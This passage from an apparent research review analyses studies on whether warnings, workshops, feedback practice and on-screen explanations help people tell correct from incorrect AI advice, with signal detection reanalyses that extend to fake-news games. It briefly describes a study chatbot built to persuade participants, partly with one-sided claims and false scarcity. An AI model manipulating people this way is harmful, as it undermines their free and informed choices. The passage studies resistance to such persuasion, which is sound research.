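*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind the experiments, reports that calls for scepticism tended to make performance worse. Judging by the switching rates, though, the warnings appear to have neither improved nor worsened people's ability to detect incorrect advice.

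The extra paragraph of caution may have added little because both groups had read that the AI could make errors and then saw many of them. Trust ratings did not reliably differ between the groups either. Another likely reason the caution had little effect is that the researchers chose at random which images the AI would get wrong. People could therefore catch an error only if they knew the right answer themselves, and the advice to use intuition gave them no new way to know it.

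### A workshop on prompts and answers

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for pupils in a French middle school, a more ambitious intervention than a text or a warning. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

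Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The final sample had 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability.

Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts were complete, and half left out information the chatbot needed.

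| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Good prompts accepted** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Poor prompts accepted** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| **Average d′ for prompts** | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Workshop pupils accepted significantly fewer poor prompts (p = 0.022) and did not differ significantly on good ones. This doesn't establish that they had become more selective, because the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.228). The difference in d′ was also not significant (p = 0.150).

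Even a clear gain in this d′ would be weak evidence about reliance on AI advice, because the pupils judged the researchers' prompts before the chatbot had answered them. The "signal" is a good prompt, so d′ here measures how well pupils told good prompts from ones that lacked information.

Clerc and colleagues found no difference in response bias, but they measured it as β, which stays close to 1 when d′ is small. Calculated from the group rates, c is −0.62 without the workshop and −0.35 with it, while β is almost the same (0.79 and 0.81). The workshop pupils therefore seem to have been more reluctant to accept prompts in general.

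The pupils also judged the chatbot's answers, which comes closer to measuring discrimination between good and bad advice. Clerc and colleagues plot the probability that a pupil called the answer correct, though they describe the result as more accurate judgement. The odds of calling an answer correct were higher after a good prompt than after a poor one, about twice as high for pupils without the workshop and about five times as high for pupils who had it. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.012).

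If good prompts produced good answers and poor prompts produced poor ones, this is a gain in discrimination, and the best evidence of one among these studies. But the researchers could not check each answer, because they did not record the chats in order to protect the pupils' privacy. They relied on separate tests, in which the poor prompts led to worse answers across the chatbots that pupils used.

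The analysis also covers only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop changed which prompts pupils accepted, so the two groups judged answers to different sets of prompts. This could make the workshop look better or worse than it was. The same problem arises with RAIR and RSR when a course changes people's first answers.

After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. Following up is a sensible response to a poor answer, but this comparison leaves out good prompts, so it can't show whether workshop pupils asked follow-ups more selectively or just more often.

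The workshop may also have made it less harmful to reject a good prompt. Pupils who had not taken it scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own. Workshop pupils who did the same scored no lower, perhaps because they had learned to write better prompts. Workshop pupils' final answers to the science problems averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils (p = 0.040). A course can improve results by teaching people what to do after they reject a suggestion, even if they are no better at choosing which suggestions to reject.

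### Less trust and less persuasion

Some studies of AI education leave out correct and incorrect advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested the effect of teaching people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. They divided 500 American adults into five groups, all of which saw the same five example conversations. One group was given only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing an example of a bad response. Some groups saw risks specific to health, and some groups got extra cards on how language models work.

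Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice. The health-specific cards lowered trust further than the general ones. The explanations of how language models work made no clear difference (p = 0.071).

Average confidence about deciding when to use AI was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.227). Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to increase this confidence. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

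The cards may still have improved judgement, because confidence can be a poor guide to how well people decide. Among people who saw only the notice, those who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about AI were the most confident. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates to compare.

The cards affected people's comfort with some uses of AI more than others. Compared with using a search engine, people became less comfortable asking AI medical questions or getting its help with managing a condition. Their comfort with using it for companionship or lifestyle advice did not clearly change. This selectiveness could be an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution, but only if AI is less dependable for the uses people became wary of, which the experiment did not test.

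*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of persuasion, found a change in behaviour without a matching change in trust. In the study, 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or played a game for about 15 minutes. Players acted as a language model in training by predicting words, imitating model answers and picking the better of two responses. Some of the examples showed how AI can manipulate people.

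A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to donate to the charity Save the Children, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a hotel the system was promoting. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched the video (95% confidence interval 1% to 66% lower). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Persuasion was less successful in all three situations, including the legitimate charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. In signal detection terms, this would be a rise in c, but calculating c or d′ requires a standard for which requests people should accept, and the study has none. A person may have good reasons to turn down a genuine charity, and the hotel system used one-sided information and claims of scarcity even though the researchers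 classed it as ethical.

Fan and colleagues also see signs of better judgement. Among the people the chatbot persuaded, players pledged more to the charity than video watchers did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game affected who refused. The participants also knew they would not really pay.

### Why the results differ

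The results are more consistent for caution (c) than for discrimination (d′). In the experiments on ChatGPT's maths answers and on tissue samples, and in the test of suggested prompts, c was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 higher among people who had read or attended the fuller lesson or warning. The Paderborn instruction is the exception, with hardly any change in either measure. The estimated changes in d′ range from −0.36 to +0.40, but most have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

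Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Puppart and Aru contrast their result with earlier successes, such as a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin. By their account, a short text warning people that an AI does worse on data unlike its training data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru mention only over-reliance, so it is unclear whether those people also rejected more correct advice.

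Puppart and Aru report that two other interventions reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. One was a five-minute text tested by Morrill and Noetel in 2023, and the other was reminders to verify an AI's answers, tested in a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues. If each study tested people on both correct and incorrect advice, as this suggests, the results would point to better discrimination, because a general rise or fall in trust can't reduce both errors. But the description of Morrill and Noetel's result is confusing because it refers to under-reliance on incorrect recommendations, whereas under-reliance normally means rejecting correct ones.

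Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. As described, this is a difference in overall acceptance, so it could reflect better judgement among the familiar clinicians or just more reluctance to follow the AI. Those clinicians may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

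What the lesson says about errors also matters. Chiang and Yin's text named a condition in which the AI does worse, so people who can recognise that condition have a reason to doubt some advice and accept the rest. The Estonian text said that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable, which may well be true but gives readers no way to tell which answers to doubt.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, describe a case where knowing AI's limits could help. If a programmer asks an AI for code without giving it access to the data file, the AI has to guess the column names, and its code may refer to columns that don't exist. A programmer who knows this will check the column names and keep using the AI, while one who doesn't may conclude that the AI is bad at programming and reject good suggestions later. Leffrang and colleagues plan to test this in an online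 programming experiment. They predict that people who understand AI better will accept less of its bad advice and, after receiving bad advice, more of its good advice.

The usual quality of an AI's advice can also determine whether people rely on it more or less. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read instructions about AI delegated decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. The AI in that experiment generally improved people's performance and showed little sign of giving bad advice. A lesson that helps people judge how good an AI is should lead them to use a good one more. The Estonian students, by contrast, used an AI that was wrong half the time.

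The timing of a warning might matter too. The Paderborn participants read their instruction once, before 216 images. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance, and suggests that constant display may work better than a single notice beforehand. A permanent reminder could prompt people to check each answer, as the warning about tissue samples may have done, or it could just keep them suspicious of all the answers.

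## Can practice with feedback improve discrimination?

A warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it mostly gives people a reason to move their cut-off for accepting advice. To tell correct advice from incorrect advice, they need a cue that differs from one answer to the next. Practice can supply one if learners judge a series of answers and find out each time whether the AI was right, because they may notice what the wrong answers have in common.

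Suppose an AI that answers legal questions often goes wrong on recent changes in the law. In a test with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, 60 of the incorrect ones and 10 of the correct ones concern recent changes. At first people accept 70% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. A warning lowers both rates to 45.5%. Practice, given instead of the warning, teaches people to reject all answers about recent changes and still accept 70% of the rest.

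| | Before | After the warning | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted** | 70% | 45.5% | 63% |
| **Incorrect advice accepted** | 70% | 45.5% | 28% |
| **d′** | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| **c** | −0.52 | +0.11 | +0.13 |

In both cases, total acceptance falls by the same amount and c rises by about the same amount. A rise in c after practice therefore does not show that the practice failed.

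In other fields, learning from sorted examples has helped people tell apart butterfly species, X-rays and the work of different painters, according to experiments cited in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023). Learners may not be able to say what they have learned. In classic experiments with strings of letters that follow hidden rules, people classify new strings with about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but can't describe the rules.

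To test whether feedback improves discrimination, which a warning can't do, researchers would randomly assign people to practice with feedback, the same practice without feedback, or a warning. They would then test everyone on new advice, because people can remember the answers to old items. If feedback works, d′ should be highest in the feedback group, and the gain should come mainly from advice that carries the cue. If people instead accept more of both correct and incorrect advice, or less of both, with little change in d′, the practice has shifted overall reliance, as a warning does.

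### Three sources of a gain

Even a clear rise in d′ leaves open what people learned. They may know more about the subject, they may know more about this particular AI's errors, or they may have picked up a general skill in checking advice. These would show up in different tests:

| What improved | Answering without AI | Same AI, new questions | Different AI, same subject | Different AI, different subject |
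|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the subject** | Better | Better | Better | No change |
| **Knowledge of this AI's errors** | No change | Better | Better only if its errors are similar | No change |
| **General skill in checking advice** | Little change | Better | Better | Better |

All three are useful, but some last longer than others. Knowledge of one AI's errors may go out of date when the developer releases a new version. A general skill would be the most valuable result for a school, but it is the hardest to demonstrate because doing so requires a test with another AI on another subject.

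### Practice on AI advice

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people about an AI's weaknesses by having them debug it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with the AI's verdict and the words it had highlighted. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of the ten in each set.

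In between, three groups worked through eight practice reviews in different orders. They said whether the AI was right and corrected highlights that seemed misleading, then found out how they had done. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, which makes it the right baseline for measuring the effect of feedback.

The training did not help. In the debugging groups, RAIR fell from 38% to 30% and RSR from 64% to 61%. These averages are hard to convert to d′. In a two-choice task, the overall share of disagreements in which people switch must lie between RAIR and 1 − RSR. After training, those values were 30% and 39%, but the reported switch fraction was 28%. The mismatch probably arises because the figures average each person's percentages, and many people had two or fewer relevant cases.

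The other published averages avoid this problem. Everyone saw eight correct and two incorrect verdicts, so the share of final answers that matched the AI and the share that were correct together determine H and F:

agreement = 0.8H + 0.2F

accuracy = 0.8H + 0.2(1 − F)

After training, agreement fell from 68% to 66% and accuracy from 67% to 63%. These figures imply that people's final answers matched correct verdicts about 72% of the time before training and 68% after, and matched incorrect verdicts about 53% of the time before and 58% after. Rounding in the published figures could account for the entire rise in matches with incorrect verdicts, but it could not make a fall look like a rise.

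He and colleagues conclude that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made people rely on it less. That doesn't fit these rates well, because a general loss of reliance should have reduced agreement with incorrect verdicts too. Instead, c stays at about −0.3, while d′ drops from roughly 0.5 to 0.3. This d′ counts every match with the AI, so people may just have become worse at judging reviews. Tiredness is a plausible cause, since they spent 51 minutes on a study that the researchers expected to take 30. The researchers found no significant difference between the changes in all four groups, including the control group.

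The practice also gave people little to learn from. The AI made only four errors in it, and the researchers say the correctness of the advice was randomly determined, so those errors may have had no pattern. The AI was right half the time in practice and 80% of the time in the test, which made the practice a poor guide to how often to trust it. People underestimated the AI both before and after the middle stage. Across all groups, they thought each time that it had been right about 5.8 times out of ten.

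The earlier tutorial on logic questions by He and colleagues had four practice questions, and the AI got two of them wrong. Among people who had overestimated their scores on the first set of questions, RAIR then rose from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%. Both measures fell among people who had underestimated their scores. The researchers suggest that the tutorial corrected overconfidence in the first group and may have created it in the second.

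Luck may explain part of the underestimators' fall, and it could also explain the overestimators' rise. The overestimators' share of correct answers rose from 46% to 51%, and the underestimators' fell from 73% to 55%, so both groups ended close to the overall average of 57%.

We can avoid the problem by comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't. Among all 249 participants, the difference in RAIR had a p-value of 0.031, above the researchers' threshold of 0.0125, and there was no sign of a difference in RSR (p = 0.65). Even a clear gain could have come from knowledge of the subject, since the tutorial also taught logic.

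### Teaching people where a model fails

Learners have a better chance of improving if the lesson is built around a pattern in the AI's errors. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a lesson of nine examples chosen to show where the AI was stronger or weaker than the learner. For each example, learners either answered themselves or deferred to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two similar examples and wrote a sentence about what the cases had in common, to help them decide when to defer in future.

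*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the researchers' earlier work, only half of the participants accurately described where an AI failed. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew exactly where it failed. Participants who identified the right areas performed significantly better. Knowing the pattern may have helped them, but people who are good at finding patterns may also be better at the task.

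Mozannar and colleagues next used an algorithm to write the rules for the learners. It starts with records of how people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI. It places each image or question in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together, then searches for clusters in which one policy, "use the AI" or "ignore it", would work better than what people already do. The same policy must be best for most cases in a cluster, and the improvement must reach a set minimum. A language model then describes each cluster and refines the description using counterexamples from inside and outside it.

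This method skips cases that people already handle well. A rule such as "ignore the AI on this kind of image" can also raise d′ in the same way as the earlier rule about dengue diagnoses.

People who had learned the rules were 5.2% more accurate at finding traffic lights in noisy road images than people who hadn't. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, the lesson had no effect, and showing the recommendations without the lesson made people less accurate. Mozannar and colleagues told all participants how well people and the AI performed, so the gain on traffic lights probably came from more than learning how good the AI was overall. However, higher accuracy does not always mean better discrimination.

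If the gain was in discrimination, it most likely came from knowledge of this AI's errors. The rules concern one model on one task, so there is no reason to expect them to help with another model or task.

### Practice at judging news

Misinformation research has tested feedback in larger studies. Participants judge whether headlines are real without AI advice, so the results can only suggest how feedback might affect people's ability to judge such advice. Real news is the signal in these studies, so response bias means a general readiness or reluctance to believe headlines.

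Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added feedback to games that teach people how manipulative news works. Players of *Harmony Square* rated eight posts before and after the game on a scale from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable). Some also judged five practice headlines at the end of the game and learned whether they were right and why. *Bad News* had a similar exercise with four headlines. The average ratings changed as follows:

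| | *Harmony Square*, no feedback | *Harmony Square*, feedback | *Bad News*, no feedback | *Bad News*, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misinformation** | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.26 |
| **Real news** | −0.36 | +0.77 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
| **Gap between them** | +0.02 | +0.96 | +0.10 | +0.46 |

Players who got no feedback mostly became more suspicious of everything, while those who got it rated real news as more reliable and misinformation as less reliable. The AUC was higher with feedback, by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square* but only 0.06 in *Bad News*, and response bias was smaller in both games. Two further experiments with *Bad News* had no group without feedback and only compared players before and after the game. The AUC rose significantly in only one of them.

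Part of this benefit probably came from correcting the cut-off. In *Harmony Square*, anyone who called a real headline misleading got a warning against being too sceptical. That could offset the suspicion the game had created, but would not by itself raise the AUC.

The researchers did not randomly assign players in these experiments. They switched the feedback on or off and compared people who played in different weeks, so the players or the news may also have differed. But Leder and colleagues also ran two randomised experiments, in which everyone played *Bad News* and some then got feedback on 12 posts. Before the game and again a week later, all participants rated a set of posts apart from those 12.

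In the first of these experiments, with 191 people, feedback lowered ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations and raised ratings of real news by 1.03, compared with the game alone. Some of this may be because people learned to use the scale differently, since they were praised only for ratings near its ends. In the second experiment, one group learned only whether each rating was on the correct side of neutral. The effects were smaller, at 0.35 and 0.47, but still in opposite directions, which a change in cut-off can't explain. Asking people to name the manipulation technique as well did not improve the results.

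Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested practice without a game beforehand. They randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. One group judged 42 headlines, half of them false, and learned after each whether they were right. A second did the same with badges, a progress bar and a chatty narrator. The third played *Bad News*, and the fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines.

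The average AUC was 0.79 without training, 0.79 after plain practice, 0.81 after practice with game features and 0.79 after *Bad News*. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 38 times as likely under no difference between the groups as under a difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in their average ratings of true and false headlines, so there was no clear shift towards belief or suspicion. But with about 70 people per group, the difference in AUC between any two groups has a margin of error of about 0.05, so a modest gain remains possible. An analysis by headline gave a faint hint of a gain, as people rated false headlines about 0.15 points lower after practice than the untrained group did.

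The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Leder and colleagues' players had just learned about particular manipulation techniques, and much of the misinformation in their tests used those techniques. Feedback helped them apply a pattern they already knew. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues collected many kinds of false headlines, as people might see them online, and left learners to find the pattern themselves, though there may not have been much of a pattern to find.

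The practice sessions had other weaknesses. The practice headlines showed their sources and the test headlines did not, so participants who had learned which sources to trust could not use that knowledge in the test. The researchers also point out that successful training on other categories usually involves more examples and repeats them, and that their participants were already good at the task. Performance even fell during practice, perhaps because the last set of headlines was harder.

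Leder and colleagues did not test feedback without a game, so their results can't show that feedback works on its own. Their tests also contained few real headlines (two in one of the *Bad News* experiments and three in each randomised one), so the gains may depend on the posts they chose.

### Help on the screen, and after it has gone

People may also discriminate better without any teaching, because the screen gives them better cues. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard physics, chemistry and maths problems. The participants had finished high school, and few could solve the problems themselves. They were split into five groups of 25, each with a different kind of support, and each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers.

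| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **Summary of the model's reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **Full reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

With arguments on both sides, d′ was 0.38 higher than with the answer alone, and c was about the same. A good course should produce this pattern, but here it appeared without one. The evidence is weak, because even if we treat all the answers as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +0.9.

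All four kinds of support may have improved discrimination, and arguments on both sides did so without making people readier to accept answers. Palod and colleagues describe arguments on both sides as the only support that truly improved discrimination, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who saw the full reasoning had a slightly higher d′ and were readier to accept answers, and those who saw the summary accepted more correct and fewer incorrect answers.

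An interface helps only while people are using it, whereas training should still work afterwards. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a trial to test whether training has this lasting effect, with 480 students at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. Over four weekly lessons on career decisions, some classes used a set of prompts called TRACE to define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, weigh their criteria and update their choice. The prompts became briefer each week and then disappeared. TRACE guides people through checking advice, so the trial tests structured practice more than feedback on whether the AI was right.

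A computer randomly assigned six classes to each of four groups: AI with TRACE, AI alone, TRACE alone, or neither. One main outcome is a score from 0 to 24 on a new decision task, which students do without AI or TRACE five days after an assessment with support. The other is how appropriately they rely on ten pieces of recorded AI advice after TRACE is withdrawn. Some of the advice is sound, while the rest contains a factual error, ignores a constraint, conflicts with the person's values or lacks necessary information. Measuring both outcomes should help separate better general decision-making from better use of AI advice.

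The reliance score is harder to interpret. Students get credit for an item only if their action, final judgement and explanation all meet its requirements, so the score combines several abilities. If the five kinds of advice are equally common, only two of the ten items contain sound advice, and students could earn part of the credit by being suspicious of all advice. Two secondary outcomes would be more informative: how often students correct a wrong first judgement after seeing the advice, and how often they abandon a right one. The first is close to RAIR and the second to 1 − RSR.

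The registry entry contains no results. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, more than three months after data collection ended. The entry refers to an internal analysis plan and to a scoring key fixed in February, before recruitment, but outsiders can't confirm from such a late registration that the main outcomes were chosen before anyone saw the data. Dropout also differed between groups. Of the 120 students in each group, 114 with AI and TRACE completed the advice test, compared with 103 with AI alone. If the missing students were mostly weaker, the AI-only group will look better than it should, and the trial will understate any benefit of TRACE.

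## How have reanalyses changed earlier conclusions?

Many studies report a single measure of reliance or belief but collect enough data to estimate discrimination and response bias separately. Other researchers have since made these separate estimates for experiments on AI advice and, in more depth, for online games that teach people to recognise fake news. The reanalysis of the game studies contradicted most of their published conclusions and started a dispute that is still unsettled.

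### Ten datasets on AI advice

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The results suggest that people who disagree with an AI more often accept too little of its advice than too much, contrary to what many warnings about AI assume. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its incorrect advice. Because the AI was also right in most disagreements, they missed correct advice in about 14% of all cases, while incorrect advice misled them in fewer than 3%.

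Their d′ was about 0.43 and their c about +0.63. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so the best cut-off for this d′ would be about −1.12. With their actual cut-off, they were right in 52% of disagreements. Always taking the AI's answer would have raised that to 62%, and using the best cut-off would have raised it to 63%. A warning that raised c by another 0.35, as several of the lessons described earlier did, would have lowered their accuracy in disagreements by about 4 percentage points if it left d′ unchanged.

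Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. They simulated the tree using answers from people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

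| When the first person and the AI disagree | First person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sides with the AI when it is right** | 34% | 71% |
| **Sides with the AI when it is wrong** | 20% | 53% |
| **d′** | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| **c** | +0.63 | −0.31 |
| **Correct final answers** | 52% | 62% |

Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage both to people's weak discrimination between good and bad advice and to their reluctance to take advice. The pooled rates suggest that reluctance matters more. The second person's d′ is barely higher than that of people with advice, but they side with the AI far more often. If people with advice had kept their own d′ and sided with the AI as readily as the second person did, they would have been right in about 61% of disagreements.

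The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the hotel-review task, where the AI was far more accurate than people, participants discriminated poorly and also accepted too little advice. Accepting more would have been enough to match or beat the second-person method. In the book-review task, where people were slightly more accurate than the AI, their overall tendency to accept advice (c) was already close to neutral, and they would have needed to discriminate much better to match that method. Encouraging people to rely on AI would therefore have helped in the first task but not in the second. Both results depend on estimated acceptance rates, so they are less certain than those from cases where the same people answered with and without advice.

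The researchers also counted AI answers as incorrect advice when the AI gave no definite answer. In a task about political headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and in the colonoscopy task, the AI sometimes gave no definite diagnosis. Ignoring an "unsure" answer takes little judgement, so counting these answers as wrong may make people look better at rejecting errors than they were.

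People who were worse at a task had more to gain from accepting advice, but they did not use it in a systematically different way from people who were better at it. Sixteen groups across four of the datasets saw explanations or other information about the AI, but neither d′ nor c changed consistently. Dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with plain advice.

The largest improvement came from telling people how accurate the AI was. In the hotel-review task, people who saw only the AI's verdict were 6.6 points less accurate than the second-person method. Those who also saw a statement of the AI's accuracy were 6 points more accurate than that method, which implies a gain of about 13 points. Much of that gain could have come from simply accepting more of the AI's verdicts, since the AI was much better at the task than they were.

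### Games that teach people to spot fake news

In *Bad News*, the browser game used in some of the feedback experiments described earlier, the player produces fake news and must win followers without losing all credibility. Over about 15 minutes, the player learns six techniques, including impersonating people, stirring up emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. The UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations supported *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. The games' designers compare them to vaccines, because a weakened dose of manipulation is meant to build resistance to the real thing. Researchers call this psychological inoculation, or "prebunking".

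The first study, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden in 2019, seemed to show that the game *Bad News* worked. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after playing. Ratings of each of the three fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04.

In 2020, Basol and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people to play *Bad News* or Tetris. Ratings of fake tweets fell further among those who played *Bad News*, and the researchers concluded that the game improved people's ability to spot misinformation. Participants also rated three true tweets, but the paper did not report those ratings. A 2021 paper on how long the effect lasts also left true items out of its main analysis. The *Go Viral!* researchers did analyse true posts, and reported that in one of their two studies players became worse at recognising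 them immediately after the game.

### The same ratings, analysed again

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data. They found five papers with usable ratings of both true and fake items, which provided eight sets of results from people who played one of the games and five from people who played Tetris or no game.

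They treated true news as the signal and measured discrimination with the AUC. For response bias they used a measure called B″D:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

If we pick one true item and one fake item at random, HF is the chance that a person accepts both, and (1 − H)(1 − F) is the chance that they reject both. B″D compares these chances and runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. A positive value, like a positive c, means that the person tends to reject items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated B″D at each cut-off on the scale and took the average.

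Some of their results were:

| | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Bad News*, 13,564 players (2019)** | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| ***Bad News*, 96 people (2020)** | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| **Tetris, 102 people (2020)** | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ***Bad News*, 58 people (2021)** | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| **Tetris, 60 people (2021)** | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
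| ***Go Viral!*, 1,771 players (2021)** | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

(The "after" values for the two smaller 2021 groups are averages of four tests over 13 weeks.)

After playing the games, people were more likely to call news false, but they were little or no better at telling true news from fake. Across all the results, bias toward calling news false rose by 0.57 standard deviations among people who played the games and 0.16 among the comparison groups, a significant difference (p = 0.012). Discrimination rose by 0.17 and 0.09 respectively, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.61).

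The rise in bias does not by itself show that the games failed, because B″D would also have risen if players had learned to reject fake news and still accepted as much true news as before. The case against the games depends on the AUC, where the evidence is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The gap of 0.08 between the games and the comparison groups has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a useful gain is still possible. Average AUC also rose in seven of the eight sets of results from the games, though usually only slightly, and in two of the five from the comparison groups.

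The largest study did show a statistically clear gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to its choice of news items. The two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would officially happen in 2019. Both had been widely reported, and players rated them an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game. The fake items were obscure inventions, such as a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. A player who becomes more suspicious of everything may start to doubt the pay dispute but will still believe the Brexit item, and so will seem more discerning.

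Results with other items fit this explanation. In the 2020 study with Tetris, the true tweets were obscure too, such as one about low TV ratings for the Super Bowl. Participants gave true tweets the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the largest study, and discrimination did not clearly improve. Still, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and none of these studies tested it by varying how obvious the true items were.

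### Why players called more news false

As with course A, the ratings can't show whether people set a higher bar for believing news or began to find all news less convincing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest several reasons for either change, including that the games may simply remind people that fake news exists and make them generally suspicious.

The mix of test items may also have contributed to the shift. Several studies used 18 fake items and only three true ones, and people who notice this have good reason to call more items false the second time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Tetris groups rated the same mix and shifted much less. There was also a shift in the main *Go Viral!* tests, which used equal numbers of true and fake items.

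Players may also have learned to recognise the techniques, but the techniques may be a poor guide to what is fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a study that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in six reputable American newspapers, and polarisation is one of the techniques *Bad News* teaches. Headlines from all kinds of outlets also use emotional language. A player who learned the lesson perfectly would then doubt a lot of true news as well.

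### Replications and a contrary result from India

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data collected by four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each team repeated the 2020 experiment with Tetris, with 353 participants in total. They used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, and planned from the start to analyse both kinds.

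All four teams found that *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets, as the original study had, but it also lowered belief in true ones. Across the teams, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. The effect on false tweets was significantly larger in one team's data (p = 0.04), but not in the four datasets combined. The AUC results after the games were about eight times as likely if *Bad News* and Tetris did not differ as if they did. The signal detection analysis was exploratory, but its results are consistent with the planned comparison of ratings.

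A study from India gave a different result. Iyengar and colleagues had 1,002 adults, recruited through Indian universities, rate Indian headlines before and after playing *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed these data too, and found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, with only a small increase in bias. The true headlines were not obvious enough to explain the result.

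However, there was no comparison group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. If the second set was easier, people would have seemed to improve even if the game had no effect. The game might also work better in India than in the Western countries where most of the other studies took place.

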